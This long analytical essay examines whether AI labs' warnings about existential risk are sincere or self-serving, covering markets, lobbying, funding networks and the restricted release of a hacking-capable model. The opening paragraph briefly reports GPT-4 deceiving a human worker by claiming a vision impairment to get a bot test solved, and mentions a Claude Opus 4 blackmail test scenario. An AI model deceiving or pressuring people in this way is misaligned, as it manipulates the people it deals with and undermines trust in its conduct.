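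Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is the best advertising "money can't buy". Its example is OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, which described how the model got a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots, after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. The card left out the prompts and other help that researchers had given the model, which made the model look more independent than it was. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, by contrast, explained that testers had set up the blackmail scenario to leave the model few options.

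Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. AI companies run television ads about organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters, not about human extinction. If fear sold AI to customers, companies would presumably use it in their ads. They could still be using fear to impress investors, who are not the main audience for those ads.

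To argue that AI companies' warnings are absurd, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. But such a report would ruin truck sales. Fear can sell AI only if buyers see the danger as a sign of quality and don't expect it to affect them.

Newport also argues that a company that believes its warnings should stop building at once, while one that doesn't believe them is profiting from the anxiety of millions. But a company could believe its warnings and still think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone more reckless. This reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, but people can sincerely believe convenient things, so continuing to build is poor evidence that a company is lying.

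Other industries have usually denied that their products were dangerous. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, recalls that American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Nuclear companies likewise played down the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril concludes that AI companies have found a radically new strategy. The simpler conclusion is that scaring people about your own product is normally bad for business, and that AI executives do it for some other reason.

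Most of the technology industry seems to think that warning about extinction is bad for business. In The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about the risk. Of those then leading such a company, only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also cites a book by the reporter Cade Metz. According to Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

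Huang was still calling talk of extinction "complete nonsense" in September 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026). Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, so it would benefit from anything that drew more money into the industry. Huang evidently doesn't think warnings do that. But his denial is no more disinterested than a lab's warning, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales.

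The labs' statements have changed over time, and more than one explanation fits. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation explain the change. One of his readers replied that Altman might have used the danger to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once it became inconvenient. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. By September 2026, with a stock market listing in prospect, Altman was warning again, which fits the claim that the warnings are marketing better than his optimism in 2023 did.

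Some people in the industry blame the warnings for making AI unpopular. Dario Amodei answered them in August 2026, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026). Amodei said the public distrusts companies and governments for reasons that go back decades, and he rejected the advice that Anthropic run a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin". He has an obvious reason to defend his own conduct, but the dispute shows that not everyone who wants AI to sell thinks the warnings help sell it.

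### Whether fear raises money

The clearest cases of fear attracting money come from the labs' early years. Musk had already called AI a possible existential threat when he helped fund OpenAI in 2015. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the next one in 2022, which raised $580 million. These donors and investors already worried about AI and wanted people who shared the worry to build it. Their funding doesn't show that investors in general pay up whenever somebody screams about extinction, as Marcus claims.

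*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction causes investment. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. The dates support this. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four months before the statement on extinction.

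In financial theory, a warning about AI could raise or lower AI companies' share prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper whose analysis and prose AI agents produced, models investors who fear that a sudden leap in AI will wipe out their wages. They buy AI shares as insurance, because the owners of AI would gain from the same leap. If the leap has a 1% probability, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly double that of other shares. Adding a risk of extinction shrinks this premium, because investors who die can't use the payout. The effect of a headline about AI killing everyone therefore depends on which part investors believe. Those who believe that AI will be enormously powerful, but not that it will kill anyone, would pay more for AI shares.

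Studies of share prices have not settled the matter. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered, and tested whether shares that respond more strongly to each kind of news earn different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for the usual influences on returns. This effect seems to be mostly about policy, because the misinformation measure peaked with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act.

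Shen's data did not yield a usable measure for safety failures in AI systems, the category closest to extinction, so the study can't show whether extinction warnings move share prices. An earlier paper, *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (2024), looked for events that shook AI companies but not the rest of the market. It lists acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation, but not warnings.

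The market's response to AI warnings in September 2026 was a rough natural experiment. On 10 September, less than two days after Coxon's thread, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported in Axios that investors were untroubled and that a possible apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". Four days later, Asian technology shares fell sharply after the heads of AI labs asked for a slowdown, according to *AI stocks crash as top lab CEOs demand emergency technology slowdown* (The News International, 2026). By 21 September, shares had also fallen in the United States and Singapore, which *AI safety warnings rattle tech stocks* (Lim, 2026) attributed to fears of both existential risk and slower development.

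The timing suggests that investors cared more about a slowdown than about extinction, but a few days of prices aren't enough to show it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic traded on a stock exchange at the time, so the losses fell on other companies. A proper test would collect many warnings, compare price changes on those days with the wider market, and exclude days with other big news about AI. It would also have to distinguish warnings from requests to slow down. No such study appears to exist, for share prices or for the labs' private funding, so claims about whether warnings benefit AI companies financially are mostly guesses.

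### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture can benefit large companies even when the rules cost them money, because many of the costs are fixed. If complying with a licence costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but half of revenue for a start-up with $20 million.

The investor Marc Andreessen made this charge in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He divided the people raising the alarm into "Baptists", who believe it, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The names come from the American economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he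 wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused the largest firms of spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" because they wanted tough rules that would shut out competitors. He made the comments to the Australian Financial Review, Business Insider reported. Yann LeCun joined the argument that followed, which Business Insider describes in *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy.

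The critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm and a fund that Ng runs both invest in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away models that a licensing system might have blocked. But the critics could also cite a real proposal that Altman made in May 2023, when he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Later that month, he and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without such regulation. This exemption would have protected most start-ups, but not one trying to overtake OpenAI.

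The companies' behaviour when legislators wrote actual rules is better evidence than either speech or essay.

| Measure | What it would do | What AI companies did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, during drafting in 2022 | Put strict duties on "high-risk" AI | OpenAI lobbied against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Require safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train | Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs; Musk supported it |
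| Proposed federal freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | Stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years | Anthropic opposed the freeze; OpenAI and Google had already asked for federal rules to override state ones |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |

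OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with Ng's theory, because a company that wanted strict rules to crush its rivals would have welcomed some of the rules OpenAI opposed. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken the European law that would bind it, even as Altman toured the world calling for regulation. OpenAI also fought SB 1047, even though the bill applied only to developers with a lot of money to spend. By May 2025, Altman was telling the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models, though he had recommended something close to that two years earlier.

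Kayser-Bril's suspicion is almost the opposite of Ng's. In his account, talk of future catastrophe helped companies avoid strict rules by making present harms look small and by presenting the makers of AI as the only people able to control it. He notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. The companies' lobbying fits this version better. But critics can't use both versions at once, because strict rules and weak rules would then both count as proof of capture, and the theory could never be proved wrong.

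The capture charge is stronger against Anthropic, which has supported binding rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic didn't support SB 53 until it exempted all but the biggest labs. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This protects small companies, which is the opposite of what Andreessen and Ng predicted.

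SB 53 might still have helped Anthropic, which already published a safety policy, so complying cost it less than it cost large competitors that had done less. Any such advantage was probably small, since writing and publishing a safety plan costs far less than training a frontier model.

A dispute about open models, which anyone can download and run, gave critics another example in July 2026. Open models are a cheap alternative to the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rent out, so all three companies might gain if governments restricted open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter in support of open models, and that Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good", but he wanted tighter limits on advanced chips reaching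 authoritarian governments. Such limits would hurt Chinese competitors, but someone who believed that powerful AI was dangerous in the wrong hands would also want them, so this case doesn't show which motive mattered more.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous to sell to everyone. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who weren't committed to using them safely. The company gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

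Although the danger in this case was hacking rather than extinction, it is a good test of the charge that such warnings are marketing, because outsiders could check whether the model did what its maker said.

Critics remembered GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI held back in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that some of the people behind the decision to hold GPT-2 back, including Amodei, now run Anthropic, and he describes their method as "scare, hype, release". He adds that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement.

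Withholding a product can make it more desirable. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on general sale. But if the claims of danger were mostly marketing, independent tests should have shown that the model was not much better than those already available.

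Early evidence seemed to suggest that the warnings about Claude Mythos were overstated. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, thought some of the first independent tests suggested that Mythos was a version of Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a handful of benchmarks. Marcus, in *reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argued that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setting. Even Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who had made an alarming video about the model, put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

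Other outsiders found good reason for the caution. Willison conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he checked one of Anthropic's claims, that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) traces a repair from late March in OpenBSD's public records and shows that the code around it was about that old. It also quotes maintainers of widely used software who had noticed, before the announcement, that security reports written with AI had suddenly become good.

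Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no investors, tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test couldn't show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

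Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding flaws from exploiting them, because an attacker needs to do both. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and finds Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics were wrong because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

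Epoch AI was much less sure about flaw-finding. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. But these organisations had also started searching much harder, with a lot of free computing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

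Anthropic was right that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting flaws, but the evidence for its claim about finding them was weaker than the announcement suggested. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just "hype". This doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company can restrict a model because it is dangerous and also welcome the publicity.

Marcus's strongest evidence is that Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June, two months after the announcement. The company had written in April that it eventually aimed to do this once it had developed safeguards, and according to its launch announcement, the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Marcus regards the safeguards as an afterthought. In October Anthropic was still limiting its models' most advanced hacking abilities to vetted security professionals, which it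 probably wouldn't have done if the danger had only ever been a story for the press. A stricter test would be to publish how often outsiders get past the safeguards.

Two cases are too few to establish how honest AI companies are about danger. GPT-2 turned out to be less harmful than OpenAI had feared, while much of the warning about Mythos held up. Anthropic's accuracy about hacking is a reason to take its reports on its own models seriously. It is much weaker evidence for claims about superintelligence, which nobody has been able to test.

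### How far to discount an interested speaker

Readers can roughly estimate how much to discount a warning from someone who might profit from it. They can compare how likely that person would be to give the warning if the danger were real with how likely they would be to give it if it were not.

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that an AI company that benefits from fear has a 90% chance of warning about the danger if it is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. After hearing the company's warning, the listener should put the chance that the danger is real at (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 7%. The warning is weak evidence because the company would probably have given it either way.

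Now suppose the speaker loses money by warning. Such people often keep quiet even about real dangers, so the probability that they warn might be 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. The same calculation puts the probability that the danger is real at (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05), or 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rare warning from someone with something to lose can be stronger evidence than a confident one from a company.

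Some people have risked a lot to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares, so he kept his, but he couldn't have counted on that. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, though he kept his stake in OpenAI.

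Others warned about AI before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. An employee at one of the leading labs, who had discussed the founders' fear privately with nearly everyone relevant, told Lovely that it is "usually" genuine. This anonymous account is not ideal evidence, but it is consistent with what Altman and Legg wrote before their companies existed.

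A sincere warning can still be wrong, however. Many people at the labs were worried about AI before they arrived, and many joined for that reason. Someone who already believes AI is dangerous may well give up money to warn the public even if there is no danger. If the probability of a false warning in the second calculation rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the result falls from 24% to about 7%, the same as for the company that profits from fear. Agreement among several colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they may all have learned the argument from the same books and friends.

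Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better witnesses than most people at the labs because they had spent decades on AI before they became publicly alarmed in 2023, so they can't have chosen the field out of fear of it. Bengio also stayed in academia while others went to work for technology companies. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, remains unconvinced. Anyone who gives weight to Hinton and Bengio's change of mind also has to give some to his view, after allowing for his years at Meta.

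## Political campaigns that spread the warnings and that attack them

Much of what the public hears about AI risk, both the warnings and the arguments against them, comes from organisations with donors, staff and press contacts. During 2026, people on each side investigated the other's funding. By November, the effective altruism movement was answering accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, as AFP reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Earlier that year, a political group with ties to OpenAI's leaders disowned a contractor that published attacks on the industry's critics.

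### Donors to groups that warn about AI

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote both the Techdirt and the Freethink articles, has traced this money for several years. At the end of 2024 she wrote in Techdirt that the effective altruism movement had put $1.6 billion into groups concerned with existential risk from AI. According to her notes, about $780 million of that came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. Another $665 million was a single gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

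These two items make up about nine-tenths of the total, and neither is a publicity budget. Weiss-Blatt counts the cryptocurrency when the institute received it, so the figure measures what the institute could spend rather than what it has spent. The $780 million combines three grant programmes, only one of which has AI in its name. Grants for AI safety pay for technical research and students as well as advocacy. The total is reasonable evidence that the movement is rich, but it gives little indication of how much anyone paid to frighten the public.

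Grants to media are much smaller and easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that Weiss-Blatt accuses of aiming prophecies of doom at children. Kurzgesagt covers many other subjects, such as black holes and the immune system, so its whole grant shouldn't be counted as spending on AI warnings. The accusation fits Rational Animations better. Its maker described discussing with Open Philanthropy how a video could lead viewers into an "intellectual rabbit hole", which suggests that the funder was interested in how the videos affected viewers.

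Donors also pay for journalism. Briceno (2026), in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, wrote for Fox News that a non-profit backed by an Anthropic investor funds reporters at major outlets, and that TIME and The Verge were among the outlets that had not disclosed it. Outlets should tell readers about such funding. But a missing disclosure doesn't show that the funder influenced a story, and the direction of any influence is unclear. An investor in Anthropic might want flattering coverage of the company, while a donor who fears extinction might want alarming coverage of the whole industry, and some of the movement's donors both invest in Anthropic and fear extinction. Comparing the funded reporters' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk would show whether the money affects coverage.

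In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt asks reporters covering any story about AI escaping control to find out who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for their work. She says reporters don't need to denounce anyone, only show which networks a warning comes from. This is good advice, and it applies to critics as well. Weiss-Blatt writes a newsletter called "AI Panic" and was preparing a book on the subject, so she also gains if people come to see the alarm as a panic.

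Some of the movement's influence did not depend on grants to newspapers. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as writing in November 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, campaigners and lab staff would sound alike even if nobody had organised them, because they had read the same things.

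### The July letter

The most detailed case for a coordinated campaign concerns an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,300 employees of American frontier labs asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article for the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) presents the letter as part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang traces the people and donors behind both.

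Some of Guidelight's links to effective altruism are solid. Page Hedley, one of its two leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and was a director of the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang also draws weaker links, mentioning that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. That fund collapsed along with his cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley arrived. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. This link is weak too, because the institute promotes technological progress, which is at odds with a campaign to slow technology down.

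Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These ties are relevant to anyone who relies on the institute's surveys of AI risk, but the results don't seem designed to cause alarm for a donor, since its superforecasters thought extinction from AI far less likely than most campaigners do.

Wang shows that people with a shared outlook and overlapping donors helped organize the letter. This is unsurprising, since someone has to draft a letter and collect 1,300 signatures, and it doesn't explain why the employees signed. The word "premeditated" is also hard to reconcile with the fact that a security failure at OpenAI set everything off. A campaign can prepare to use the next accident without causing it or knowing when it will happen.

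### Money for elections

Both sides also spend money on elections, through similar structures. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. It has to name its donors, but certain non-profits that campaign on political issues do not have to. A donor who wants privacy can give to such a non-profit, which passes the money to a super PAC.

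In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI regulation. According to Wang, Public First provides most of the money for a super PAC called Jobs and Democracy, to which Adler also donated in April. Wang adds that Anthropic is the largest contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte's campaign committee and the second largest to Ted Lieu's, and that both men introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Federal law forbids companies to give directly to candidates, so these rankings add up donations from a company's employees and its political committee. They show that people at Anthropic like the two congressmen, but can't show that the company bought a bill.

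Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the other side, opposes candidates who want to regulate AI, including the New York politician Alex Bores. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the PAC was starting with more than $100 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete. Marc Andreessen's venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is another major backer. The firm's head of government affairs took part in the early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies, along with Brockman and Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying.

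OpenAI says it has nothing to do with Leading the Future. In May it told WIRED that it had given the group neither funding nor "any other support", and in June it said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had donated as private individuals and that it had no view into the group's operations. Lehane, who WIRED reported "helped set up" the group, has said he is no longer involved in running it. But in June Nathan Leamer, the head of Leading the Future's sister organisation, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, which the company again denied. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, says congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants".

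The evidence shows that OpenAI's president helped to finance the super PAC and that OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped to start it, but not that the company itself funds or directs it. Either way, the industry is divided. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman was calling for a slower pace while the super PAC was opposing politicians who wanted to regulate AI.

| Money | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
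| Effective altruism to groups concerned with AI and existential risk | $1.6 billion | Weiss-Blatt's estimate to the end of 2024, including research |
| Open Philanthropy to two YouTube channels | $11.8 million | Grants to Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million | Gift announced in February 2026 |
| Leading the Future's starting funds | More than $100 million | Commitments reported in August 2025 |
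| Greg Brockman to Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal donation |

Critics of the AI-risk movement usually quote the first figure in the table, while critics of the industry usually quote the fourth, which measures something different. The movement has given far more over the years, but mostly to institutions that don't take part in elections. In electoral politics, the industry's group started with at least five times what Anthropic gave to the other side. These early sums are not totals for the midterm campaign, and they exclude the companies' own spending on lobbying and advertising.

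### Paid influencers and fake accounts

The campaign against AI regulation also relies on fear. Build American AI is the non-profit sister organisation of Leading the Future. In spring 2026 an agency working for it offered Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, money to spread its message. She wrote about the offer in WIRED instead. Agencies were pitching deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, and an agency employee told her the aim was to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' safety.

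Obsolete collects several other reports, many by Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a self-described AI industry watchdog. Johnston found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. Johnston also documented fake accounts that promoted posts from groups the super PAC backs.

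In the most serious accusation, Lorenz and Johnston linked two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", to the industry group Build American AI. Two weeks before an attack on Altman's property, "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". If the link is right, people working for the group were posing as violent opponents of AI while others in its circle blamed such language for real attacks.

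Some of these reports are better supported than others. Lorenz received the influencer offer herself, and Leading the Future confirmed that its vendor had used the platform. The claim about the two accounts depends on whether Lorenz and Johnston correctly identified the people behind them. Johnston campaigns against the companies, and Lovely, who repeats the findings, clearly detests their lobbying. Lorenz is harder to dismiss as a partisan because she also criticised Coxon's thread.

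### Whether someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation

The dispute over Jacob Coxon is partly about when his fear of AI began. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and thinks the extinction argument is wrong, first took Coxon's resignation at face value but changed his mind after looking into Coxon's past. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had been part of the effective altruism movement before he joined a lab, and was not a programmer who became frightened by his work.

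Goertzel's evidence is that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to use technology in politics, which has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. He also says that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation ran for people interested in the long-term future. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits. Goertzel is sure the programme existed, but he calls the exact amount "online gossip" because the foundation's records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

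If all of this is correct, Coxon's fear is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the labs, since he already had it when he arrived. Goertzel makes this point fairly and also accepts that the fear seems "heartfelt". But a scholarship four years earlier is not payment for a thread in 2026. Coxon's past also doesn't affect his most important factual claim, that many colleagues share his fear, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it in their own names.

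Goertzel goes further and calls the resignation part of an organised strategy to manipulate the media. He notes that 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice group, has told young people to take jobs at AI labs and change them from inside, and that Coxon told TIME he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. Both facts are consistent with such a plan, but also with a man who took common advice, lost faith in it and wanted a new job. Coxon defended his motives to Axios, saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This addresses the suspicion that he was promoting Anthropic, but not Goertzel's claim that he was promoting a cause.

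Nine days later, on 24 September, Pirate Wires announced a story alleging that a PR firm called DEY., which represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Pirate Wires is a technology publication whose founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for the venture firm Founders Fund. A forum user, SmokingJoe (2026), reproduced the announcement in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. The announcement quotes no reply from him or DEY. to the new claim.

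The Wall Street Journal interview was ready before the thread appeared, which shows that Coxon prepared. The claim that DEY. was involved rests on sources Pirate Wires does not name. Pirate Wires cites "familiar sources" for its report that DEY. booked Coxon's interviews. It cites a single source with "direct knowledge" for its report that DEY. had also booked the author Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

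It matters when DEY. began working with Coxon. If it was before 8 September, his denial was false and the launch was professionally run. If it was a few days later, when broadcasters across the country already wanted him, he may have been telling the truth when he spoke, and the firm was only managing existing attention. The claim about Soares, if correct, suggests the earlier date, because booking interviews around an event requires knowing about it in advance. But a publicist for Soares could have heard about an embargoed story without having any part in it. A dated email to a television producer would settle most of this.

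Even if the first version is right, much still depended on chance. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come". The two accounts are compatible, since a person can plan a launch carefully and still draw an audience a hundred times larger than expected.

### The backlash on X

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, asked the opposite question, whether the people attacking Coxon and his allies were themselves part of a campaign. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that had spread the criticism. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability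 law made new regulation unnecessary.

All nine had existed for a long time, and each spiked just after Coxon's resignation or Dario Amodei's essay on pacing. The busiest accounts included those of the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three groups that oppose AI regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Johnston concludes that industry insiders and political groups were behind much of the backlash. He also names frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a left-wing critic, Jim Stewartson, who regards fears about AI as industry hype.

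Johnston is involved in this dispute himself. His group investigates AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025 during the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. He concedes that well-funded groups are also trying hard to spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. He says the accusation of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston can't tell from his data how much of the backlash came from the industry, because he looked for accounts that were pushing a particular message. To estimate that share, he would need a random sample of all critical posts, including those by people with a few hundred followers. Keyword searches also miss phrases the searcher didn't think of, and software that sorts posts by topic can mistake sarcasm or a quotation for support. Two people could measure how often the software made that mistake by independently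 classifying a few hundred of the posts.

A spike also doesn't show that anyone coordinated it. Coxon's thread was the biggest AI story of the year, and people who dislike AI regulation had an obvious reason to respond at once. Suppose a coordinated campaign would produce such a spike 95% of the time, and people reacting independently out of annoyance would produce one 90% of the time. Someone who thought coordination was 50% likely should then raise that to about 51%. The attacks on METR are similarly weak evidence of coordination, since Johnston himself thinks Amodei's essay prompted them.

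Better evidence of coordination would be payments, shared drafts, identical wording from accounts that don't follow each other, or posts prepared before the news broke. The reports about Build American AI contain some evidence of this kind, and Johnston's count of posts adds little to it. His account does document an open alliance, since the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" at about the time that President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The same caution applies to the three policy accounts that shared Coxon's thread so quickly, which might have been waiting for it or might simply have been online.

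### How much organisation can explain

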